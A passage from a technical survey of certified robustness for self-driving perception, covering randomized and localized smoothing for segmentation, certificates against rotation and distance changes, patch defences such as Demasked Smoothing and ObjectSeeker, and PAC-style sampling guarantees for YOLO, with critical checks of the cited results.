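CIG rises much less, by 1 to 4 points throughout. On Cityscapes at σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, it goes from 0.89 to 0.90. At σ = 0.5, the certified share of the frame grows by 11 points but CIG by only 3, so many of the newly certified pixels have coarse or wrong labels.

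The improvement extends to object boundaries and to thin or rare classes, where SegCertify struggled. On the first 100 Cityscapes images, abstention fell from 19.3% to 13.7% on boundary pixels and from 5.1% to 3.7% elsewhere. The average abstention rate across the 19 classes fell from 21% to 16% at σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75. Pixels in thin or rare classes are still about three times as likely to be left unlabeled as the average pixel.

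### When a coarse label is enough for driving

A coarse label is enough when the car would act the same way for every class it covers. If something is in the lane ahead, "vehicle" is as useful as "truck", because the car has to stop or go around it either way. At the side of the road, using the Cityscapes group "construction and vegetation" removes no information the planner needs, since buildings and bushes don't move.

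The distinction matters when the planner has to predict movement. "Human" covers a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h and a cyclist riding at 20 km/h, who need different amounts of room. "Dynamic obstacle" covers both a parked lorry and a child. "Obstacle", which covers both "building" and "person", is adequate for something already in the car's path but not for something on the pavement, because a driver slows down for a child at the kerb but not for a building there.

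As tuned, AdaptiveCertify does not resolve the common confusion between "building" and "person". When applied in the order the definition requires, the Cityscapes cutoffs move a pixel with a small margin up exactly one level, to groups such as "vehicle" and "human". The label "obstacle" lies above that level, so pixels confused between "building" and "person" stay blank unless one class has a clear majority. The grid search maximised CIG, which gives almost no credit for such a broad label. For a planner, though, a certified "obstacle" in the lane is nearly as useful as a certified "truck", and much more useful than a blank.

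A carmaker would do better to build the hierarchy from the car's possible responses and to weight the score by how serious it is to confuse them. The hierarchy should keep "road" apart from everything that a car must not hit, as the Cityscapes hierarchy does. A label that covered both would be easy to certify, but the car couldn't use it to decide where to drive.

### The best certified accuracy so far

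The figures below are the highest from these experiments when unlabelled pixels count as errors and the fine label is required. The SegCertify figures come from runs by Anani and colleagues, and the DenoiseCertify figures, obtained with the ViT, come from Laousy and colleagues.

| Radius | Cityscapes | Settings | Pascal Context | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 89% | SegCertify, σ = 0.25, τ = 0.75, 100 runs | 67% | DenoiseCertify, σ = 0.25, τ = 0.75, 100 runs |
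| 0.34 | 86% | SegCertify, σ = 0.25, τ = 0.95, 500 runs | 54% | DenoiseCertify, σ = 0.5, τ = 0.75, 100 runs |
| 0.54 | 76% | SegCertify, σ = 0.33, τ = 0.95, 500 runs | 40% | same as Cityscapes |
| 0.67 | 47% | DenoiseCertify, σ = 1.0, τ = 0.75, 100 runs | 28% | same as Cityscapes |

(The 86% holds out to radius 0.41. The two groups used 200 and 100 images, so gaps of a point or two mean little.)

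The figures at radius 0.67 are probably easy to beat. SegCertify at σ = 0.33 reaches that radius with a threshold of about 0.98, which requires at least a little over 1,000 runs. It certifies 76% of Cityscapes pixels at τ = 0.95, so a drop below 47% at the higher threshold would be surprising. Nobody seems to have run DenoiseCertify with a high threshold and many runs, or combined it with merged labels, though the two methods are compatible, with denoising acting on the network's input and merging on its output.

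Later work has not improved on these results. In December 2025, Massena and colleagues measured 85% for SegCertify at radius 0.17, slightly below the 2024 result. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) cites nothing later than AdaptiveCertify as an improvement on smoothing for segmentation. Slides from ANITI (2026), an AI research institute in Toulouse, still use the 2021 algorithm as the example of how to certify pixel labels on large networks. Research on denoising has continued for classifiers, and the ImageNet gains of Hedayatnia and colleagues suggest that segmenters lag behind.

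## Localized noise and certificates for the whole segmentation map

SegCertify certifies each pixel separately, so its count of certified pixels is valid but pessimistic. An attacker can add only one perturbation to an image, and the perturbation that changes one pixel's label may not change another's. A collective certificate instead bounds how many labels can change under a single perturbation.

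### Two distant pixels and one budget

Suppose we take two pixels from an image, one on a cyclist at the left edge and one on a traffic sign at the right edge. The network labels the cyclist pixel using only the left half of the image and the sign pixel using only the right half. Each pixel has a certified radius of 0.30, and the attacker has a budget of 0.35.

The per-pixel certificates guarantee nothing here, because the attacker's limit of 0.35 exceeds both radii. But flipping the cyclist pixel takes a change of norm 0.30 in the left half, and flipping the sign pixel takes the same in the right half. The squared ℓ2 norms of changes to separate regions add up, so flipping both takes √(0.30² + 0.30²), or 0.42. The attacker can therefore flip either pixel but not both. With k separate regions, flipping a pixel in every one takes √k times the norm needed to flip one.

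Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, were the first to use this. Their certificate ignores any perturbation outside a prediction's receptive field, the part of the input that can affect that prediction. They tested it on graphs, where a network labels every node. On Citeseer, a set of scientific papers linked by citations, the average number of attribute changes that the certificate tolerates rose from 7 to about 350. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) and *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) apply the same approach to poisoned training data, where the attacker has one budget of corrupted examples for a whole test set.

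The 2021 method needs strict locality, meaning that each output depends only on a small, known part of the input. Fischer and colleagues objected that modern segmenters use information from the whole image. Every receptive field then covers the whole image, and the collective bound is no better than the per-pixel count.

Ordinary smoothing can't supply the missing information about location. Its certificate for a pixel is a ball, which limits only the size of a perturbation, so a change in the far corner of the frame counts the same as an equally large change next to the pixel. If the budget exceeds both radii in the example, any perturbation of that size lies outside both balls, and the certificates don't rule out that it flips both pixels.

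### Weak noise nearby, strong noise far away

Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, get the information about location from the noise itself. They divide the image into a grid and smooth each cell's labels with a different noise pattern:

1. Pick a grid cell whose pixels need labels.
2. Draw noisy copies of the whole image, with standard deviation σ_min in that cell and larger values in cells further away.
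3. Segment each copy, keep only the labels in the chosen cell, and count the votes at each pixel.
4. Repeat for every other cell and stitch the pieces into one map.

The noise level rises in equal steps with the distance between cells, towards a maximum σ_max. With σ_min = 0.15, σ_max = 1.0 and a grid of 3 by 5 cells, the noise level is 0.15 in the cell itself, then 0.32, 0.49, 0.66 and 0.83.

The classifier theorem still applies. Dividing every pixel value by its own σ turns the uneven noise into ordinary round Gaussian noise, and the theorem then holds in the rescaled coordinates. If q is the share of votes for a pixel's label, the label stays the same for every perturbation δ with

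Σ δ_d² / σ_d² < (Φ⁻¹(q))²,

where the sum runs over all pixel values d. This is a weighted norm, and the weight 1/σ_d² is small wherever the noise was strong. In the 3 by 5 example, a change in the most distant cells counts for about a thirtieth of an equal change in the pixel's own cell.

Suppose the network in the two-pixel example can now use the whole image. Each pixel's prediction is smoothed with noise of σ = 0.2 in its own half and σ = 0.8 in the other, and each label gets 93.3% of the votes, so Φ⁻¹(q) = 1.5. An attacker who perturbs only a pixel's own half needs a norm of at least 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30 to flip its label, and one who perturbs only the other half needs at least 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.20. Flipping both labels at once takes a norm of at least 0.41, almost as much as under strict locality.

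The strong noise also makes the votes for a pixel less consistent if the network relies on the far half to label it. If both shares fell to about 86%, one perturbation of norm 0.30 might flip both pixels, and localized noise would lose its advantage over uniform noise with σ = 0.2 and a share of 93.3%.

### The linear program over pixels

With many pixels and cells, finding the attacker's best way to spend the budget is an optimization problem. Let b_c be the squared ℓ2 norm of the change within cell c, and let w_nc be the weight of cell c in the certificate of pixel n. Write η_n for (Φ⁻¹(q_n))², the level that the weighted change has to reach before pixel n loses its guarantee. The variable t_n is 1 if the pixel keeps its guarantee and 0 if it loses it. The program minimises Σ t_n subject to

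Σ_c w_nc b_c ≥ (1 − t_n) η_n for every pixel n, and Σ_c b_c ≤ ε².

The first constraint allows t_n = 0 only if the attacker has perturbed the right places enough, and the second limits the total perturbation to the budget ε. No perturbation within the budget can bring the pixel count below the minimum. Each budget needs its own program, but all the programs use the same noisy runs.

Programs with yes-or-no variables are slow to solve at this size, so Schuchardt and colleagues let t_n take any value from 0 to 1. The bound stays valid but becomes weaker, because the attacker can "half flip" a pixel. In the two-pixel example with localized noise and a budget of 0.35, the exact program gives 1 guaranteed pixel and the relaxed one gives 0.55. At a budget of 0.25, the relaxed program gives 1.26, although neither pixel can change. To avoid losing pixels that cannot change, they first set aside every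 pixel whose own certificate covers the whole budget, count those in full, and run the program on the rest.

Using one budget variable per cell and grouping pixels with similar η_n also shrinks the program. Rounding η_n down within each group keeps the certificate valid. For a half-scale Cityscapes frame with 24 cells and 2,048 groups per cell, this cuts the number of variables from about 2.1 million to about 49,000. Solving one program takes a few seconds, far less time than running the model on the noisy samples.

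### Soft locality

The certificate is valid for any network, even one in which every pixel of the image affects every label, because the noise limits the influence of distant regions. Where σ is large, a small change to the image hardly alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can hardly alter the votes. The 2021 method is the limiting case in which the noise outside the receptive field becomes infinite and the weights there drop to zero.

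Localized smoothing helps only if the network is softly local, meaning that it labels a pixel mostly from nearby content and tolerates heavy noise elsewhere. A segmenter that relies on the far side of the street to tell road from pavement will do badly. With a single-cell grid the method reduces to uniform smoothing, so a user who tries several grids can always fall back on the per-pixel result.

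### Results on Pascal VOC

The main segmentation experiments used 100 images, shrunk to 166 by 250 pixels, from Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. The segmentation model was a U-Net, which combines coarse and fine image features. The certificates for each image had 99% confidence. The baseline was a version of SegCertify that gives each pixel its own radius instead of one shared radius.

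Schuchardt and colleagues compare methods by the mIoU of the smoothed map without an attacker and by the average certified radius. This radius is the area under the curve of certified pixel accuracy against the budget, with abstentions counted as errors. They trained a separate network for each noise setting and looked for settings that beat the baseline on both measures.

An initial check enforced strict locality by cutting each image into four quadrants and segmenting each one with the rest of the image blanked out. Localized smoothing matched the baseline's mIoU and raised the average certified radius by up to 22.4 percentage points (presumably 0.224).

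The ordinary U-Net gained less from localized noise. With a 3 by 5 grid and 10,240 votes per pixel, the baseline with uniform noise of σ = 0.1 had an mIoU of 46.3% and an average radius of 0.24. Localized noise with σ from 0.09 to 0.2 raised the mIoU by 6.1 points and the average radius to 0.25. The size of the mIoU gain is odd, because each network's own cell is barely less noisy than in the baseline and most other cells are noisier. Part of the gap may come from training, since the localized networks were trained on 15 noisy copies of each image for every one used to train the baseline.

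These results depend heavily on the linear program. For one network with localized noise from 0.15 to 1.0, certifying each pixel separately gives no guarantees beyond a budget of 0.45. With 10,240 runs and 41,500 pixels, even a unanimous vote certifies a pixel only up to 2.97σ, which is 0.45 at the weakest noise of 0.15. With uniform noise of 0.2, the same bound is 0.59. The linear program extends the localized limit to 1.15, though very few pixels still have a guarantee near that point.

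### The price in noisy runs

Every cell needs its own noise pattern, so 10,240 votes per pixel on a 15-cell grid require 153,600 noisy images, while the baseline needs 10,240. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with equal numbers of images. They did the same on 50 half-scale Cityscapes frames with a 4 by 6 grid, using DeepLabv3, a segmenter with widely spaced filters that take in more of the scene.

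| Dataset and network | Noisy images per frame, localized | Noisy images per frame, SegCertify | mIoU range in which localized smoothing does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, U-Net | 153,600 | 10,240 | above 35.3% |
| Pascal VOC, U-Net | 153,600 | 153,600 | 52.4% to 57.8%, and above 60.8% |
| Cityscapes, DeepLabv3 | 3,686,400 | 153,600 | below 21% |
| Cityscapes, DeepLabv3 | 153,600 | 153,600 | below 11% |

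On Pascal VOC, most of the gain disappears when the baseline can use as many images as localized smoothing. With 153,600 votes per pixel, the baseline's largest possible radius rises from 2.97σ to about 3.72σ. Localized smoothing splits the same images over 15 cells, which makes the radius at its most stable pixels a fifth smaller. The remaining gain is for the more accurate networks, which are the ones people would want to use.

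Localized smoothing fails on Cityscapes. Even at an mIoU of 21%, which is too low for driving, it needs 24 times as many images as the baseline to outperform it.

Massena and colleagues cite 153,600 runs and 1,204 seconds per image for this method on Cityscapes. Both figures match the last row of the original paper's table, where each pixel gets only 6,400 votes. Massena and colleagues also put the overhead at about 15 times that of SegCertify, but that factor comes from the Pascal VOC grid. On Cityscapes, it is 24 for equal votes per pixel. Fischer and colleagues used 100 runs, so 153,600 is about 1,500 times as many.

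Schuchardt and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the Cityscapes result. DeepLabv3 may be less local than a U-Net, the distance between grid cells may be a poor guide to what the network uses, and the networks were trained only on uniform noise at the σ_min level. The last reason alone could explain much of the failure. In tests by Anani and colleagues, SegCertify lost more than half of its correctly certified pixels when the noise was doubled from the training level, and in the Cityscapes experiment the distant cells could be several times noisier than anything in training. Training on localized noise required too much computation at this resolution, so it is unknown how much of the lost performance it would recover.

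Graphs suit the method better because a node's neighbours usually carry most of the information about its label. On Citeseer, localized smoothing increased the average certified radius against deleted attributes by a factor of up to three and raised accuracy by about 7 points.

### A count without names

The linear program certifies how many pixels keep their labels, but not which ones. In the two-pixel example, it guarantees only that one of the two does. Pixels whose own certificates cover the whole budget are known individually, but the program doesn't identify the additional pixels it counts.

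This is a serious gap for a self-driving car. If a collective certificate guarantees 98% of the pixels in a half-scale Cityscapes frame, about 10,500 pixels are left without a guarantee. A pedestrian who is 46 by 46 pixels at full resolution covers about 530 pixels at half scale, so an attacker could erase every pedestrian in the scene. The whole-image bounds that Massena and colleagues derive from Lipschitz networks are also pixel counts.

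The program can be restricted to a chosen set of pixels, such as all those labelled "person", without extra noisy runs, because the pixel certificates already hold jointly. But this doesn't help with a single pedestrian. A Cityscapes cell at half scale is 128 by about 170 pixels, so a pedestrian usually fits into one. The pedestrian's pixels then share the same weights, and the attacker can affect all of them by putting the entire budget in that cell. The collective bound then equals the per-pixel count computed with the weakest noise. In the Pascal VOC example above, that limits the pedestrian's radius to 0.45, while uniform noise of 0.2 could reach 0.59.

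Collective certificates are more useful for large regions. The road surface may spread over a dozen cells, and having to divide the budget among them would limit how much of the road an attacker could relabel with one perturbation. A planner would still need to distinguish scattered pixels at risk from a patch in the car's own lane. Running the program on the lane alone could show this, but much of the advantage would be lost again.

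## Rotation, displacement and stickers: certificates for changes other than pixel noise

When the car ahead turns by ten degrees, thousands of pixel values change, many by a lot. A sticker on its bumper can turn a whole block of pixels from black to white. Both changes are far larger in ℓ2 norm than any radius in the preceding sections. Certificates that cover them work either by representing the movement as a single number, such as an angle, or by hiding parts of the image.

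### Noise on the angle and noise on the pixels

The classifier theorem also applies to noise on quantities other than pixel values, such as rotation angle. Suppose a network classifies copies of an object turned by random angles from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. If the true share of copies that get the same label is 95%, the formula gives a radius of 10 × 1.645, or about 16 degrees. The majority label then holds for any turn smaller than that, however many input values the turn changes.

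This works only if the system can rotate the object in its own data, as it can with a 3D point cloud of a whole object, where a rotation multiplies each point's coordinates by a matrix. The 2021 SegCertify experiments included a network that labels the parts of 3D objects. They used 1,000 random rotations for each of 100 objects and applied the usual test at every point. Accuracy was 0.69 with a certificate for rotations of up to about 5 degrees and 0.61 for up to about 10 degrees, compared with 0.77 without smoothing. The theorem also assumes that two rotations in a row equal one rotation by the sum of the angles. This is true for rotations about a single axis but not in general for rotations about three axes, which these experiments used, so the proof has a gap.

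Neither a camera frame nor a lidar scan captures the far side of the vehicle ahead, so software can't work out exactly what the sensors would have recorded if that vehicle had been turned. *COMMIT* therefore still adds noise to the pixel values and lidar coordinates, and gets the turned scenes from a driving simulator.

### Why the range has to be cut into small steps

Suppose that turning the car ahead by 30 degrees changes the image by an ℓ2 norm of 10. With σ = 0.25 that is 40 standard deviations, and median smoothing would need percentiles so extreme that no sample could estimate them. A turn of a tenth of a degree changes the image much less, so *COMMIT* covers the whole range with many small certificates:

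1. Render the scene at 600 angles between −30 and +30 degrees, 0.1 degrees apart.
2. Measure the ℓ2 distance between neighbouring scenes, both for the image (M_x) and for the lidar points (M_p).
3. At each angle, run the detector on 1,000 noisy copies and sort the outputs.
4. For each output, read off the percentiles Φ(−s) and Φ(s), where s = √(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²).
5. Keep the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit found at any angle.

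Every angle in the range lies within one small step of a rendered angle, so the percentile lemma for median smoothing covers it. If neighbouring scenes differ by 0.20 in the image and 0.15 in the lidar points, and both noise levels are 0.25, then s = 1 and the limits are the 16th and 84th percentiles. The same formula allows different noise levels for the two sensors. For changes of distance, the simulator moves the leading car from 10 to 15 metres away in 500 one-centimetre steps.

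The number of runs limits how large a step may be. The 95% confidence applies to the whole range of angles, so each of the 600 angles gets a failure probability of 0.05/600. With 1,000 runs, even the most extreme output then gives a valid limit only if s is below about 2.35. The published pseudocode divides the failure probability among the angles but not among the 14 limits of a 3D box, so the total over all the limits can be up to 70% instead of 5%. The true failure rate is surely much lower, and dividing among the 14 limits as well would only reduce the largest permitted s to about 2.26. Even at 95% confidence per scene, about three of the 62 test scenes could have a false certificate.

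The proof also assumes that no two scenes within a step between rendered angles differ by more than the scenes at its ends. *COMMIT* supports this with plots of randomly chosen pairs but does not prove it. The plots cover only images, and only steps of up to 0.06 degrees, while the certificates use steps of 0.1 degrees. The lidar data seem more likely to break the assumption, because when a beam slides off the edge of a turning car, it lands on whatever is behind and the recorded point jumps by metres.

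### From seven ranges to a bound on 3D overlap

Seven numbers describe a 3D box: three for its centre, three for its size and one for its heading. The certificate covers only the vehicle directly ahead, so the detector's list of boxes reduces to one box and needs no sorting. The procedure above gives each number a lower and an upper limit.

The lower bound on the IoU divides the smallest possible intersection by the largest possible union. The intersection calculation starts with the smallest permitted box's footprint on the road and a polygon that encloses this footprint at every position and heading the limits allow. Subtracting the polygon's area outside the true car from the footprint's area, then multiplying the result by the smallest possible overlap in height, gives the smallest intersection. The largest union is the volume of the true box plus that of the largest permitted box, minus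 the smallest overlap between them, calculated in the same way.

Suppose a car is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the predicted box has the right size, height and heading, but its centre may be off by up to 20 centimetres in each horizontal direction. The polygon containing every possible box measures 4.4 by 2.4 metres, or 10.56 square metres, of which 2.56 lie outside the car. The footprints overlap by at least 8 − 2.56 = 5.44 square metres, so the IoU is at least 5.44/10.56, or about 0.52. The real worst case is 0.75. The bound is lower because it subtracts the area outside the car on all sides, although a box that sticks out in front cannot also stick out behind.

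This looseness may partly explain why no detector has any certified scene under rotation once the required IoU exceeds about 0.6. The KITTI benchmark requires 0.7 for cars. Searching the seven ranges directly for the worst box would give a tighter bound without any more runs of the network.

### Which detectors held up

The test scenes, 62 for rotation and 62 for distance, come from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. All are set in one simulated town and show a blue, red or black car ahead, with or without buildings and pedestrians. The images are only 64 by 87 pixels. MonoCon uses only the camera, SECOND uses only lidar, and CLOCs and FocalsConv combine the two. All four detectors found every car in ordinary simulated test data. The noise level was 0.25 for rotation and 0.5 for distance, and the detectors were trained with noise of the same strength.

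Each cell gives the percentage of scenes certified for detection with a confidence of at least 0.8, followed by the percentage certified for a box with an IoU of at least 0.5.

| Detector | Turn up to ±10° | Turn up to ±30° | Distance 10–11 m | Distance 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon (camera) | 76 / 0 | 76 / 0 | 65 / 42 | 27 / 0 |
| SECOND (lidar) | 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CLOCs (both) | 89 / 100 | 50 / 53 | 68 / 79 | 61 / 48 |
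| FocalsConv (both) | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

CLOCs did best overall. It is the only detector with a certified box over the full range of either rotation or distance, and it has the highest detection rate when the distance varies. FocalsConv has 100% certified detection under rotation but no certified box under either change. *COMMIT* gives 100% certified detection and 53% certified IoU as its main results for rotation, but the first figure is for FocalsConv and the second is for CLOCs.

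FocalsConv can score 100 for detection and 0 for box overlap in the same scenes because the detection test takes the highest confidence of any vehicle box, wherever that box is. The 0 reflects real errors, not just a loose bound. Simulations of thousands of angles within ±15 degrees found at least one angle in every scene at which the smoothed detector's box overlapped the true one by less than half. If a planner receives a detection without a reliable position for the car ahead, it can do little except brake.

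SECOND's certified detection rates of 0% under rotation are mostly due to the confidence threshold. Its confidence scores tend to fall below 0.8, and with a threshold of 0.5 its certified detection rate is 100% for rotations up to 25 degrees. The 100% reported for its boxes is doubtful, because another table gives 0% for 15 of the same scenes.

Smoothing improved the detectors' worst-case performance under rotation as well as making them certifiable. At the worst angle within ±30 degrees, the unsmoothed CLOCs detected the car with enough confidence in 3% of scenes, while the smoothed version is certified to do so in 50%. For MonoCon the figures are 32% and 76%. The certificates are close to the smoothed detectors' measured worst case in most of the rotation tests, but not always in the distance tests. Between 10 and 12 metres, the smoothed FocalsConv detected the car at every tested distance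 in 97% of scenes, but it is certified for only 5%.

Of all the changes in this literature, a car turning or braking is the closest to everyday driving, and it happens without an attacker. Unlike the certificates for pixel noise, this certificate requires the scene rendered at every angle, so an engineer can compute it for a simulated scene before the car is sold, but the car cannot compute it for a live camera frame. It is best read as a thorough simulator test, with a proof covering the gaps between the tested angles. It takes 600,000 noisy runs per scene and covers one change at a time. A real car usually turns and changes its distance at the same time, and a grid over both would have 300,000 points and require 300 million runs.

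The noise is also strong for lidar. If the coordinates are in metres, as is usual, a σ of 0.25 to 0.5 moves each point by a quarter to half a metre, and a car is about two metres wide.

### Why a small radius says nothing about a sticker

An adversarial patch can change the pixels in a small region of an image by any amount. Turning one pixel from black to white changes its three colour values by 1 each, which gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.73, twice the largest radius at which SegCertify certified street scenes. A square patch covering 1% of a 1,024 by 2,048 frame is 145 pixels wide, and changing each of its colour values by 0.5 gives a norm of about 125.

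Defences against patches rely on the patch being in one place. If a mask covers the patch, the attacker can't influence what the network outputs from the rest of the image. The system doesn't know where the patch is, so it tries a fixed list of masks, at least one of which must cover it. The guarantees involve no random noise and hold with certainty, provided that the attacker keeps to the assumed number and size of patches.

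### Segmentation: hide, fill in and compare

Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) introduced Demasked Smoothing in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*. The method works with any ready-made segmenter. It hides part of the image, fills the gap with plausible content using an inpainting network, and segments the result. The inpainting provides content for the hidden pixels, which the segmenter also has to label.

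The method has two modes. In recovery mode, the system cuts the image into columns as wide as the largest expected patch and makes five masked copies, each showing every fifth column. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two copies. If a pixel gets the same label in all five copies, that label still wins by at least three votes to two when a patch is added. The same holds when a patch is removed, because restoring the original content changes the same region. So if a pixel gets the same label in all five copies of a camera frame that may already contain a patch, the system would also give it that label without the patch.

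Detection mode raises alerts but does not correct the segmentation. Each mask hides a single column, and the masks overlap so that every patch lies entirely behind at least one of them. On a frame 2,048 pixels wide, 14 masks, each 290 pixels wide, are enough for a patch 145 pixels wide. The system outputs the ordinary segmentation and flags each pixel where any masked copy disagrees with it. If an attacker changes a pixel's label, the copy that hides the patch is unaffected, so the system either flags the pixel or would have flagged it without the attack.

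Yatsura and colleagues tested the method on ADE20K, a dataset of varied photographs with 150 classes, using BEiT-B, a transformer segmenter:

| Mode | Patch size | Pixels correct and certified | mIoU without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | none | none | 53% |
| Detection | 1% of the image | 64% | 53% |
| Recovery | 0.5% of the image | 46% | 25% |

Detection mode leaves the segmentation unchanged but raises false alerts on about 20% of pixels, even though they are labelled correctly. Recovery mode raises no alerts but loses more than half of the mIoU. On average, it certifies only 13% of a class's pixels, compared with 41% for classes that fill much of the image, such as road, building and sky.

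The method handles small objects poorly, which matters for driving. On a Cityscapes-sized frame, a 0.5% patch is 102 pixels wide. A pedestrian 46 pixels wide who stands inside one column is visible in only one of the five copies, and in the other four the inpainting network will most likely paint in the background. The majority vote then removes the pedestrian even with no attacker. The pixels are not certified, since one copy disagrees, but recovery mode still outputs a label for them. In detection mode, at least one mask covers the pedestrian completely, so those pixels will nearly always raise an alert. A better segmenter would not fix this, because any mask large enough to hide a patch also hides a person of the same size.

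Detection mode is therefore more useful for a car, with alerts treated as possible obstacles. False alerts over a fifth of the frame would be a serious nuisance, although street scenes may produce fewer than ADE20K images. Column masks outperformed horizontal ones. Yatsura and colleagues attribute this to the horizon, because a vertical slice shows some sky, buildings and ground. Nearly every street scene has that layout.

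### Detection: hide half of the image

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) defends object detectors against patches that make objects disappear. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and runs the detector with each side of each line hidden in turn, for 120 masked runs plus one on the full image. If a line misses the patch, hiding one of its sides removes the whole patch, and the detector can usually recognise an object from the part still visible. The defence doesn't require knowing the patch's size or shape in advance.

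The 121 runs produce many boxes for the same object. The system discards a box from a masked run if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box of the same class from the full image, then merges the remaining boxes that overlap heavily. An attacker might plant a box in the full-image output to get a good box discarded, but the planted box has to cover more than 60% of the good one, so it also covers part of the object. If a masked run finds exactly the right-hand 60% of a pedestrian, the final output is certain to include a "person" box that covers at least 0.6 × 60%, or 36%, of the pedestrian.

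To certify an object, the procedure goes through every possible position of the patch and checks that some patch-free run yields a good enough box. It needs the human-drawn box to do this, so it measures the defence on a test set and does not issue certificates on the road. The table gives the share of labelled objects certified with the detector YOLOR and a patch of 1% of the image, on Pascal VOC and on COCO:

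| Position of the patch | Pascal VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of the image away from the object | 59% | 42% |
| Closer, without touching it | 47% | 29% |
| On the object | 18% | 16% |
| Objects found with no attacker | 80% | 60% |

The defence lowers ordinary AP by only about one point. But the certificates in the table guarantee very little, because an object counts as detected if a box with the right label touches any part of it. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a box covering the entire image would pass. A variant that guarantees an IoU of 0.5 certifies 48% of objects on VOC and 38% on COCO, but only for patches far from the object. The guarantee also covers only missed objects, so a patch could still make the detector report a pedestrian who isn't there.

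Results are weakest for patches on the object, which is probably the position that matters most on a road. People who want to hide themselves or their vehicle will wear the pattern or stick it on. On COCO, 47% of objects are smaller than the patch, so a patch placed on one of them can cover it completely, and no detector could then find it. The results for distant patches are more relevant to a poster or a sticker on another vehicle, and they barely change when the patch grows from 1% to 10% of the image.

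That stability matters because a poster takes up more of the frame as the car approaches it. Through a camera with a focal length of about 2,260 pixels, typical of Cityscapes, a poster 64 centimetres wide fills 1% of the frame at 10 metres and 4% at 5 metres. Demasked Smoothing needs an upper limit on the patch size in advance. Its recovery results get steadily worse as patches grow to 2%, but its detection mode still performs well at 5%.

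An attacker can also use two patches. Xiang and colleagues tested a defense that hides two regions at once. They used 200 VOC images and two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image. Certified recall was 52% when the patches were far from the object, 25% when they were near it and 5% when they were on it. These figures are estimates, not proofs, because there are too many pairs of patch positions to check them all, and the test covered one in 2,500.

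## Sampling the original network instead of smoothing it

Randomized smoothing certifies a majority vote over noisy runs, so it gives no guarantee to a carmaker that runs its detector unchanged, once per frame. Two recent methods also run a network on many randomly perturbed images, but they use the results to make a statement about the original network. However, the statement covers most perturbations of a given size instead of all of them.

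Such a statement is called a PAC guarantee, for "probably approximately correct". The user chooses a distribution of perturbations and an uncovered share u, the largest fraction of perturbations allowed to break the property. The failure probability α is the chance of drawing a sample that wrongly indicates that the true share is at most u.

### Object disappearance in YOLO

*Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of guarantee against object disappearance, which occurs when the detector no longer returns any box that has the right label and overlaps the human-drawn box by a required IoU of 0.5 or 0.7. In the main experiments, the perturbation changes every pixel value by a random amount drawn uniformly between −1 and +1 grey levels or between −2 and +2.

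Deterministic verification cannot handle a network as large as YOLO. Even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 GB of memory for a 640 by 640 pixel colour image. Existing verification tools for detectors handle only a few layers and leave out the non-maximum suppression filter. Liu and colleagues' method includes the filter.

### Step one: a range for every output number

Before the filter, YOLO returns a fixed number of candidate boxes, 25,200 in the paper's calculations. Each box has a position, a size, a confidence score and 80 class scores, which makes about 2.1 million numbers per image.

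The method first runs the network on 30,000 perturbed images and records the largest change in each of these numbers. It then runs the network on 5,000 new perturbed images and finds the smallest single factor that stretches all the recorded ranges enough to contain every new output. The stretched ranges form a region that should contain nearly all the outputs the network can produce under this noise.

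Once the first batch has fixed the ranges, each new image matters only through one number, the stretch it requires. The sample size therefore doesn't depend on the number of outputs. In the notation used here, the number of images needed in the second batch is

N ≥ (2/u) ln(1/α) + 2 + (2/u) ln(2/u).

When the uncovered share (α in Liu and colleagues' notation) and the failure probability (β) are both 0.01, the three terms are 921, 2 and 1,060, so 1,983 images are enough. This gives 99% confidence that at least 99% of random perturbations produce an output inside the region.

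The formula comes from a general theorem about optimization with sampled constraints, and it gives a larger sample size than this problem needs. The probability that all N draws fall below the top share u of a distribution is at most (1 − u)^N, so 459 images would give the same guarantee. At the same confidence, the 5,000 images actually used bound the uncovered share at about 0.09%.

### Step two: checking the filter exactly

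The second step asks whether the filter can lose the object for any output in the region. It looks for one candidate box that passes two tests everywhere in the region:

1. The box always has the right class, a confidence of at least 0.25 and the required IoU with the true box.
2. Any other box that could suppress it also has the required IoU with the true box.

If such a box exists, the object can't disappear, because the box either survives the filter or loses to another good box.

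Suppose the required IoU is 0.5 and box A always overlaps a pedestrian well, with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.8. Box B covers mostly the legs, with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.7. If B can overlap A by more than the filter's limit of 0.45, B may score higher than A on some output, and the filter would then delete A. If B's IoU with the pedestrian can also fall to 0.4, the filter could return only a bad box, so A fails the second test.

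Liu and colleagues give this search to Gurobi, a commercial optimization solver. IoU is a ratio, which is awkward for a solver, so they test one trial value t at a time by minimising the intersection minus t times the union. If the minimum is not negative, the IoU is at least t throughout the region. They repeatedly halve the range of t to narrow it to within 0.00001. The check takes 4.9 seconds per object on average and adds no sampling error.

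### Step three: discarding impossible counterexamples

The region lets every output number vary independently, so it contains combinations that no image produces. When the second step fails, it returns a specific bad output y, and the third step tests whether the network can produce anything close to y.

Measuring the distance from y to the nearest sampled output is not enough, since genuine outputs with millions of dimensions also lie far from one another. The method therefore first measures how far apart genuine outputs are. It takes 3,000 of them and compares each with 10 others, recording the nearest distance B′ and the furthest distance A′. The constant C is the largest value of B′/(A′ − B′) among the 3,000. The method then measures the nearest distance B and the furthest distance A from y to 2,000 new outputs, and calculates

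r = (B − C(A − B)) / (1 + 2C),

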